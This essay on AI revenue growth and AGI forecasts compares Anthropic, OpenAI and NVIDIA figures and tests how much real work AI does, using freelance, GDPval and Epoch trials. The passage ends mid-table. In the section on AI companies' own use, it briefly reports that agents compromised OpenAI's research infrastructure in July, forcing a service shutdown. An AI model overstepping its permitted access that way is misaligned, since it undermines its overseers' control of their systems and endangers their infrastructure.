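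Some also suspect that developers attract customers by selling at a loss. Wiblin answers that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At a 70% margin, customers pay more than three times what it costs to serve them. Analysts disagree about which costs to include, so Wiblin claims only that Anthropic probably charges more than twice its costs. That would mean Anthropic isn't selling below cost, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from better AI.

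The revenue method could give a date that is too late as well as too early. Another reader notes that competition could hold revenue down, so an Automated Coder might arrive while the leading developer was earning far less than the threshold.

### The charge of circularity

A bolder version of the argument has circulated online among forecasters. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years and was close to $10 billion at the end of 2025. The leading developer will probably be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. If the trend continues, revenue will cross that wide range in only two years, so AGI will arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

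Critics say this argument is circular. A company could hardly earn $10 trillion a year within three years unless it had AGI, so anyone who predicts that revenue is also predicting AGI. If a gym's membership doubled every year, it would exceed the country's population within a couple of decades, and we would expect the gym to stop growing rather than the population to boom.

Defenders reply that the gym's growth will stop because it will run out of people, whereas AI has no such obvious limit, since it could in principle do any work that people do. This is fair, but it moves the argument away from revenue. The two sides disagree about whether AI will actually learn to do all that work, and revenue growth can't settle that.

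The objection holds for future revenue, which can't be evidence because nobody has observed it, but past growth can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that full automation is near. She thinks revenue has an 80% chance of tripling next year if it is near, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If revenue does triple, her 20% should rise to 33%, and a second tripling should raise it to 50%. She reaches these estimates without assuming that full automation is near. But if she thinks AI that falls well short of full automation is just as likely to triple its revenue, the tripling shouldn't change her estimate.

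The speed of revenue growth therefore matters as much as the amount. AI not much better than today's might eventually earn $10 trillion a year, after firms had spent a decade or more building products on it and reorganising. Such AI could hardly earn that much by 2029, because firms wouldn't have had time to make those changes. Revenue that high by 2029 would suggest that AI could take over jobs with little preparation.

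### The disagreement about slowing growth

Erdil also extends a revenue trend to a threshold, and he gets a much later date mainly because he expects growth to slow.

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue starts at $105 billion and keeps tripling every year, it reaches Erdil's $20 trillion threshold in 2031 under his formula. If the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling of revenue, the date is about 2034. If it falls by 30%, as Erdil prefers, the date is 2051. The threshold is a guess, but a tenfold error in it would move the 2031 date by only two years, while a 30% slowdown with each doubling moves it by 20.

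The 30% rule has fit AI developers' revenue badly for almost two years. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and has doubled four times since. Four reductions of 30% would have cut growth to about 30% a year by now, but revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. This isn't a direct test of Erdil's forecast, because he proposed the rule for NVIDIA's sales.

There are still good reasons to expect a slowdown. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), but companies about to sell shares routinely issue such warnings. The supply of computing power is better evidence. Wiblin says the world's supply triples every year. A developer whose computing power grows at that rate can triple its revenue each year while earning the same from each chip. To grow tenfold a year, it has to more than triple its revenue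 per chip annually. It can do that for a while by raising prices, running its models more efficiently or using fewer chips for research, but it will eventually have no more research chips to move, and customers will resist ever-higher prices.

Wiblin also expects limited chip manufacturing to slow the growth of computing from about 2030. A slowdown that late would matter much less than one that began now. If the developers' revenue kept tripling every year until the start of 2030, it would reach about $4.4 trillion a year. If growth then dropped to 50% a year, revenue would reach Erdil's threshold in late 2033, compared with 2039 if growth dropped to 50% a year immediately.

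## What AI companies have earned, and what drove the growth

Until October 2026, anyone studying AI revenue had to rely mostly on run rates that companies announced or journalists obtained. Anthropic then published accounts going back to 2023 because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

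### The revenue record

All figures in this table are in billions of dollars, and each run rate is for the end of the period.

| Period | Anthropic, booked | OpenAI, booked | NVIDIA, booked | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.041 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.386 | – | – | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | – | – | 9 | 21 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | about 3.4 | 57.0 | – | – |
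| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | – | – | 9 | 21 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | – | – | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | about 6.7 | 96.2 | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 10 | 115.8 | – | 50 |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | – | – | – | 81 | 50 |

Financial Express (2026) gives the annual figures from Anthropic's prospectus, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives most of the quarterly ones. Two quarterly figures come from subtraction. For example, Anthropic booked $4,585 million in 2025, including $2,545 million by the end of September, which leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter.

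OpenAI's $10 billion figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter and nearly tripled from a year earlier, and the figures for those two earlier quarters are rough estimates based on these growth rates. The 2024 run rates come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025). NVIDIA's quarters end about four weeks after the calendar quarter, and its latest figure comes from the results it published in November 2026.

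Anthropic's run rates mostly match its accounts. Its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Wiblin used for May. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, between the reported run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October.

Booked revenue also helps to settle conflicting reports of OpenAI's run rate at the end of September. The company told investors it was about $50 billion, while another report put it at $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. You and Bye put the run rate above $40 billion in August, which means at least $3.3 billion in revenue that month. A $70 billion run rate would mean about $5.8 billion in September, leaving less than $1 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July. A $50 billion run rate would leave up to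 about $2.5 billion for July, which is more plausible.

The best figure for the whole generative AI market is still Exponential View's estimate of about $175 billion a year in June 2026. No other company devoted to developing models had reached $1 billion a year when last reported, according to You and Bye. Most of the remaining revenue presumably goes to large technology companies such as Google and to firms that build products on other companies' models.

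OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue run rate of about $131 billion by the end of October. Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion a year, according to PYMNTS (2026), so the combined run rate is about 0.33% of that value.

### Reasons to discount the figures

Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept 20%, its run rate would be $73 billion under OpenAI's method instead of $81 billion. The difference affects comparisons between the two companies, but it can't account for much of a ninefold rise in ten months.

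AI companies also buy from one another. Snowflake, which sells data software, agreed to spend $200 million on Claude and offers it to its own customers, according to Blocks and Files' *Snowflake leans into Claude with $200M Anthropic spend as growth holds* (2025). Adding Snowflake's AI sales to Anthropic's would count some of the money twice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. Meta has real uses for Claude, such as improving its advertising software, but it is also an AI developer that could cut back if investors lost interest in AI.

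Suppliers invest in their customers too. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and four other chip and technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Such deals can inflate the suppliers' sales but not Anthropic's, and $26 billion is small compared with NVIDIA's sales of $116 billion in one quarter.

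The revenue Anthropic gets from rivals copying its models is harder to estimate. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic is trying to limit this, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that its revised filing doesn't show how much revenue comes from distillation. Rivals buy these outputs as training data, not to get office work done, and they may stop buying once their own models are good enough.

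OpenAI's revenue from adverts in ChatGPT has reached a run rate of $3 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That is about 6% of OpenAI's total. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so this revenue has little to do with how much human work AI can take over.

### How the forecasts have done

In early 2025, Erdil drew three lines for NVIDIA's revenue, two of them curved. The next table starts all three at $150 billion a year in January 2025, with the curved ones initially growing at a rate of one doubling a year. It compares them with NVIDIA's quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

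| Quarter ending | Straight line | Growth falls 30% per doubling | Constant growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $210 billion | $238 billion | $252 billion | $228 billion |
| July 2026 | $270 billion | $345 billion | $424 billion | $385 billion |
| October 2026 | $290 billion | $385 billion | $505 billion | $463 billion |

In October 2025, NVIDIA's revenue was slightly below the 30% curve, the one Erdil preferred. A year later it was well above that curve and approaching the constant-growth curve, which he had called unrealistic. The starting figure is rough, and if it were 10% higher, the latest result would be closer to the 30% curve.

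The growth over the past year is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on that starting figure. NVIDIA's revenue rose by 103% in the year to October 2026, which is close to the 100% that constant growth implies and well above the 62% implied by the preferred curve and the 38% implied by the straight line. In the latest quarter, it grew at an annual rate of about 110%.

If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion threshold in early 2032. If his 30% slowdown began now, revenue would get there in about 2043, instead of in 2057, as it would if the slowdown had begun in 2025. Less than two years of growth without a slowdown has therefore made the projected date 14 years earlier. Someone who uses this method should revise their forecast a good deal, though NVIDIA's growth could still slow at any time.

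NVIDIA is preparing for more growth. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, largely because of long-term deals for memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It also depends less on the largest cloud companies than it did. Its sales of data-centre products to those companies rose by 71% in a year, while sales to other customers rose by 195%. Both groups are still buying on guesses about what AI will earn.

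In December 2025, Dwarkesh forecast that AI developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If that means at least $200 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic would get there by mid-2028 even with revenue growth of only 30% a year. In the podcast episode, Dylan Patel expects them to earn hundreds of billions in 2027. OpenAI alone expects $105 billion that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

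The forecast will probably come true early, and it could be much too low. To pass $1 trillion by the start of 2030, the two companies' revenue would have to grow about 90% a year, which is slower than in any year so far.

Dwarkesh always expected AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars before it could replace most knowledge workers, so reaching that level early doesn't refute his view of what AI lacks. He told Dylan Patel that models are still far from doing a white-collar worker's whole job. The early revenue does show that he underestimated how fast partly capable AI could earn money, and that AI can earn this much while people still hold most of the jobs.

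### Whether growth is slowing

Anthropic's growth fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026. The right-hand column shows how much revenue would multiply in a year at each quarter's growth rate.

| Quarter | Growth on the previous quarter | Equivalent over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 48% | 4.7x |
| Q1 2026 | 132% | 29x |
| Q2 2026 | 144% | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | 47% | 4.6x |

Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 was almost the same as in the last quarter of 2025, just before the biggest acceleration in the company's history. The third-quarter figure is therefore weak evidence that its growth is settling down. The first half of 2026 was exceptional, and growth of 36x a year had to end soon.

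One quarter's growth is also too little data to tell exponential growth from linear growth. If Anthropic keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will book $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. If it instead adds $5.4 billion, as it did in the third, it will book $22.4 billion, only 10% less. The difference would be clear by the third quarter of 2027, when exponential growth would bring in $79 billion and linear growth $39 billion.

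The October run rate is an early sign of slower growth. If sales kept rising at the pace they had since July, Anthropic would book about $22 billion in the fourth quarter, an increase of 29%.

OpenAI's growth has been even less steady. The company told ynet that its run rate rose by more than 70% in the third quarter (*האוויר יצא מהבועה*, 2026). The run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the company was running nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

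Adding the two companies' run rates together removes the effect of customers switching between them. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $55 billion in March, $105 billion in August and $131 billion at the end of October. That is growth of roughly 11x a year, then 7x, then 2.5x. You and Bye had already noticed the slowdown from 11x to 7x. The dates and amounts are uncertain, but 2.5x is slower than the growth in 2024 or 2025, and the slowdown looks real.

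Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed much less than past experience would suggest. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, includes data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Anthropic's quarterly revenue doubled three times between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. A fall of a third each time would have cut its quarterly growth rate from 48% to about 14%, but it was still 47%.

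The developers expected growth to slow sooner. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2x growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected 4x or less. By the autumn, OpenAI's run rate had grown 2.4x since the end of 2025, slightly more than planned, and Anthropic's had grown 9x.

If their revenue grew 2.5x a year, the two companies would reach $20 trillion in 2032, about a year later than at 3x. The slowdown so far therefore changes a revenue forecast very little, but the forecast would change a great deal if growth kept falling, for instance to 50% a year by the end of 2027.

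### New customers and bigger bills

Most of Anthropic's growth over the past year came from customers it already had. Its net revenue retention, which compares what customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year ago, was about 900%, according to Financial Express' report on the revised filing. That means those customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Snowflake's rate was 125%, and Blocks and Files describes 115% to 125% as best in class for fast-growing software companies.

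We can use this to estimate how much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If those customers multiplied their spending by nine, they spent about $12.4 billion in the same quarter a year later. Total revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion from new customers. Existing customers would then account for about 70% of the increase. This is approximate, because Anthropic may calculate retention over a different period or leave some customers out.

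The number of Anthropic customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the past 12 months also rose quickly, from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Many of these were probably existing customers that spent more, since a firm that spent $20,000 in one year and $180,000 in the next would join the group. These large customers supplied 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and PYMNTS reports that they include more than half of the 500 largest American companies.

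A ninefold increase in spending in one year fits badly with the idea that setup is the main limit on AI use, because these firms had already completed legal review and connected the software. However, large companies often start with a trial in one department, and their spending can grow ninefold simply because other departments join. In that case, AI is still spreading, but within firms already counted as adopters.

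OpenAI's recent growth also came mainly from businesses. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for it in the third quarter, only slightly more than in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Revenue rose by almost 50% over the same period. OpenAI says its run rate from business customers doubled, and its president, Greg Brockman, says they now supply most of its revenue (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

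### Better models and the share from coding

Better models are the most likely reason existing customers spend so much more. Anthropic's quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which You and Bye link to the boom in coding agents. The timing fits this explanation, and a gradual spread of existing technology is unlikely to have produced such a jump.

OpenAI's results also suggest that customers notice differences between models and spend accordingly. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound partly to demand for OpenAI's newer models. The article's sources blame the stall that followed on a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. But customers may respond to a weak launch by switching to a rival, so OpenAI's revenue is a better measure of how its models compare with others than of how capable AI is.

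Figures for how much AI revenue comes from coding are hard to find. In August 2025, Claude Code had an annualized revenue run rate of more than $500 million, out of more than $5 billion for Anthropic as a whole, according to Banker.bg's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). That puts coding's share at about 10% at minimum, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. The figure is also old, because use of Claude Code had grown more than tenfold in the three months before Anthropic gave it, and growth accelerated sharply in 2026.

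The share today must be much higher if coding agents caused most of that acceleration, but Anthropic's accounts are little help in checking this because they divide revenue by how customers pay. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most revenue comes from charges for the text that models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Both categories could include programmers and insurance clerks.

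Software is an unusually favourable market for AI. If most of the $131 billion in revenue comes from coding, that revenue is evidence that AI is very useful in one kind of remote work, and the gap between AI revenue and wages in other remote work is even wider than the totals suggest.

### Falling prices and scarce computing

Price cuts had a fairly small effect on Anthropic's slowdown. Lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had bought as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Some would have bought less, so 52% is a generous estimate.

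Prices matter more when customers can switch to a free model. Pinterest trained openly available models on its own data and cut the cost of some operations by more than 92% compared with closed commercial models, according to ynet. AI does the same work in those operations for less than a twelfth of the money, and perhaps none of that money goes to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions competition from cheaper models, many of them Chinese, alongside Anthropic's slower growth. If such competition is the cause, slower revenue growth doesn't mean that firms are finding less for AI to do.

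Anthropic's costs suggest it was also short of computing power. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing under short-term deals, even though the company says these cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. In total, it spent about $10 billion on computing that quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year.

Holding back models may also have slowed developers' revenue growth without slowing progress in what AI can do. Dylan Patel argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their best systems off the market for safety reasons, which lets competitors catch up with the systems they do sell.

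Dylan Patel's figures for computing capacity, measured by the electricity data centres draw, help separate the effects of supply and demand on revenue growth. He says OpenAI started 2026 with two gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each will end the year with more than five. OpenAI's revenue run rate has grown 2.4x this year, about as much as its power supply. Anthropic's has grown ninefold on a similar increase in power, so it now earns roughly three times as much from each gigawatt as it did at the start of the year, a rise that can't continue indefinitely.

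### Revenue per chip

In early 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip). He pointed out that this was close to world output per person and had barely changed since ChatGPT launched, although models had improved enormously. Revenue had grown because the industry was using more chips.

The comparison with a person is apt because, on his estimates, an H100 performs about as many calculations a second as a human brain. His figure for all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 is equivalent to about four million H100s. If the supply tripled every year, as Wiblin says it does, there were about 21 million by the middle of 2026. The calculation is then:

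$175 billion ÷ 21 million = about $8,300 a year per H100-equivalent

If supply grew by 2.5x a year instead, revenue per chip would be about $11,000, and at 4x about $5,500. All of these estimates are somewhat too high, because the chip count leaves out Google's and Amazon's own designs. So revenue per chip has probably stayed flat or fallen since Erdil's estimate, even though the industry's revenue has multiplied several times. He had written that a fall by the end of the decade wouldn't surprise him.

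Power figures give a similar result for OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they had about four gigawatts at the start of 2026 and should have at least ten by the end. Dylan Patel says new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. If the six added gigawatts are three times as efficient as the first four, the companies' computing power would grow 5.5x over the year, while their combined revenue run rate had grown 4.4x by October. Revenue per unit of computing would be down about a fifth overall, with Anthropic's up about 60% and OpenAI's down more than half.

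At the hourly rate of a full-time job paying $50,000 a year, a person who worked day and night would earn about $210,000. A chip could bring in that much if it did an ordinary worker's job with a brain's worth of computing and customers paid the full wage. The actual figure, $8,300, is about a twenty-fifth of that. A shortage of chips can't explain the gap, because the calculation is for a single chip. This supports Dwarkesh's view that current systems fall well short of human workers.

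The gap could have other causes. Developers use many chips for research and training, which bring in no revenue directly, and social media companies use many to choose posts and adverts. Human-level AI might also need far more computing than a brain, in which case each chip would do only a fraction of a job. Competition may matter most, since it could keep the price of AI work close to the cost of the computing. Revenue per chip could then stay near $10,000 even as AI took over more jobs.

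Anthropic's prices are some evidence that competition hasn't yet gone that far. Dylan Patel says computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and that anyone can earn more than that by running a free model. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from the computing that serves its customers. Its customers are paying several times the cost of the computing for a better model, when they could have a slightly worse one for much less.

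## How much AI does where adoption is easy

AI revenue may be low because firms are slow to adopt AI or because AI can't yet do the work, and company accounts can't show which. A better test is to look where adoption is easy, such as at a firm where everyone already has the software, understands it and may use it freely. If slow adoption is holding AI back elsewhere, AI should do nearly all the computer work at such a firm. If AI lacks important abilities, people there should still have plenty to do, and the firm should keep hiring them.

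### Inside the AI companies

Adoption is probably easiest at the companies that make the models. Their staff understand AI and often get new models before customers do, and the companies pay only for computing when staff use the models.

AI now does most of the programming at these companies. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a revised filing described in Financial Express. The figure was 80% a few months earlier, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

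Claude's share of the code overstates its share of the work, because engineers also decide what to build, review code and find out why things fail. If engineers spent half their time writing code and Claude did 90% of that without taking any of their time, each could do about 1.8 times as much work. In practice, someone also has to check what Claude wrote. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

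In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with humans supervising. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, it means Claude didn't lead about three quarters of the work at a company with very few barriers to using it.

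OpenAI's figures also show heavy use alongside a large human role. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. But running time doesn't measure output, because an agent may spend hours on something a person would do in minutes.

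Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. These interventions may have been brief, so AI could still have saved most of the time, but the agents needed a person who could tell when something was going wrong. OpenAI also says that very little of what its agents produce is high-level planning, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

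People may still be doing some of this work only because they are still learning what the newest models can do. Security rules also caused delays. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. But such delays last weeks or months, so if they were the main obstacle, AI should be doing nearly all of this research within a year or so.

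The figures could also go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

### What continued hiring shows

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier. It therefore added about 3,300 people in the year Claude took over most of its coding.

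Anthropic's hiring is strong evidence that Claude can't yet do every remote job for less than a salary. If it could, Anthropic would have had little reason to hire so many people, most of whom presumably work at computers.

But the hiring doesn't show that Claude does little. A company with more ideas than staff may want more engineers once AI makes each of them more productive, as Gans and Goldfarb's model would suggest. Hiring is also weak evidence about 2028, because a company that expected to automate a job in two years would still want someone to do it until then.

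Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million over the same year. This is weak evidence that its employees got more done, because a developer can also raise revenue per employee by selling more computing or charging more for it.

It would help to know which jobs Anthropic was filling, because junior jobs could disappear while total headcount rises. According to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The article predicts that human internships at OpenAI will be scarce. But companies also use internships to find future senior staff, and AI that does an intern's tasks doesn't help with that.

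### An employer that tried to automate itself

Epoch AI is a useful comparison because it understands AI well but doesn't sell it. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks based on their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to its own staff.

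In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. That is a big improvement on an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job, in which AI failed every task. But work that earns 65% of the marks may still need an employee to finish it. Epoch tested newer models in November, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

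Eleven tasks from one organisation can't represent all office work, but they do show AI falling short for an employer that was willing to adopt it and knew how.

### Freelance projects

Freelance work also has few barriers to adopting AI. Someone who wants a logo needs only a usable file, and it hardly matters to her whether a person or an AI made it. She can switch to AI without reorganising a company or changing an employee's job.

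Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) turned such work into a test, the *Remote Labor Index*. They collected real projects, mostly by buying old work from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240. Each consists of the client's brief and files, and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took 29 hours and cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less.

An AI system gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

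When the test was released in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, met the test's standard on 2.5% of the projects. These projects were cheaper than average, accounting for 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Greater willingness among clients to use AI wouldn't have prevented these failures, which included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

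By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (The 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* is an earlier score for Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects.)

If the odds of success kept growing at that pace, about sevenfold every eight months, the best rate would be 58% in March 2027 and 91% in November 2027. This is a very rough projection from two data points, and some of the increase came from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first systems had one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second AI agent to criticise their work.

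Cost could also be a problem. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each success would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. They chose the limit so that most attempts would stay under it, but a client would also have to spend time checking which attempts had succeeded.

Clients seem to be replacing some small jobs with AI. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. That drop may overstate AI's effect, since all postings on Upwork fell by 19.1%, perhaps partly for other reasons. Demand is also moving towards other projects, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

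### Documents with full instructions

AI does much better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test that consists mostly of research and writing. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a customer. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

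Other experts in the same occupation compare unlabeled work from an AI and a professional. In the first results, on 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%.

This is good evidence for the view that slow adoption hides what AI can do. If AI wins more than twice as often as it loses against experienced professionals, firms should be able to hand many more documents over to it than they do now.

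However, the professionals who wrote these tasks had already done part of the job. An account manager normally has to find out what the customer wants and which prices are current, but here the prompt and files contain everything needed. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on private company software, talking to other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When they removed some of the context from the prompts, the models did worse.

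### Why the scores differ so much

The gap between 15.8% and 74% is probably due mainly to the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so their test contains a lot of animation, 3D design and audio. AI is generally worse at these than at text. Progress between the tests can't explain the gap, because the newer model has the lower score.

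The length of the work seems to matter less. Freelance projects take about four times as long as *GDPval* tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on the longer projects. AI can fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but finish some programming in minutes that would take a person hours. But in its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the success rate fell as tasks got longer.

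AI also does worse when it has to find the relevant information itself. In February, the best score was 30% on a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks that hides the useful files among irrelevant ones (Brand and Burnham). On a harder test from November, covering 11 valuable fields such as chip design and law, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and the finance tasks required searching through thousands of files. The 12% score doesn't mean AI can do only 12% of such jobs, because the tasks are meant to be hard and safety filters blocked some of the work.

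None of this measures whether AI can do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work with clients or in teams, such as tutoring and project management, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI could do that work.

### Work that AI can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a lot depends on whether AI can easily check its own work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explains that AI can write tests for some software and then keep changing the program until it passes them. A bad decision along the way does little harm, because a failed test reveals the problem and AI can try again.

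In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI could complete easy-to-check software projects half the time, even ones that would take a person between a month and several years, if they didn't need new ideas. That is about 20 times AI's time horizon in METR's tests. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a third to a half of METR's. Together, his estimates imply that AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer for easy-to-check projects than for ordinary tasks at AI companies.

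He also tried this himself. On two software projects that would take people years, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Developers can also use the checks to train their models, so progress is fastest on this kind of work. Greenblatt finds that AI's judgement improves substantially more slowly. He thinks that only a small part of AI research is easy to check, since experiments can be expensive and the results need interpreting. Even so, he almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%.

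The same weakness affects freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to AI's inability to check its work and fix mistakes, especially when that requires looking at the work or operating it. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A person who opened the model would see the problem immediately.

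The Center for AI Safety also had an AI judge the projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. A client who relied on such a judge would accept a lot of work that human evaluators rejected.

### Running a small business

Running a business is even harder to check, because the owner may not discover a mistake for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Wiblin concludes that AI still failed in later trials, which included a café, though less badly.

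Adoption was easy in these trials because the owners had invited AI to take over. Running the shop also required no rare expertise. An ordinary shopkeeper knows not to sell below cost because a customer asks, and Erdil and Barnett expect common skills of this kind to be hard for machines. But a few shops are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about remote work, much of which involves no bargaining with the public.

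### How much each explanation covers

We can use the test scores to divide the shortfall if we assume that each test represents its kind of work and that every task counts equally. This table splits each $100 of wages into pay for work that AI fails at and pay for work it can do.

| Kind of work | Pay for work AI fails at | Pay for work AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with full instructions | $26 | $74 |
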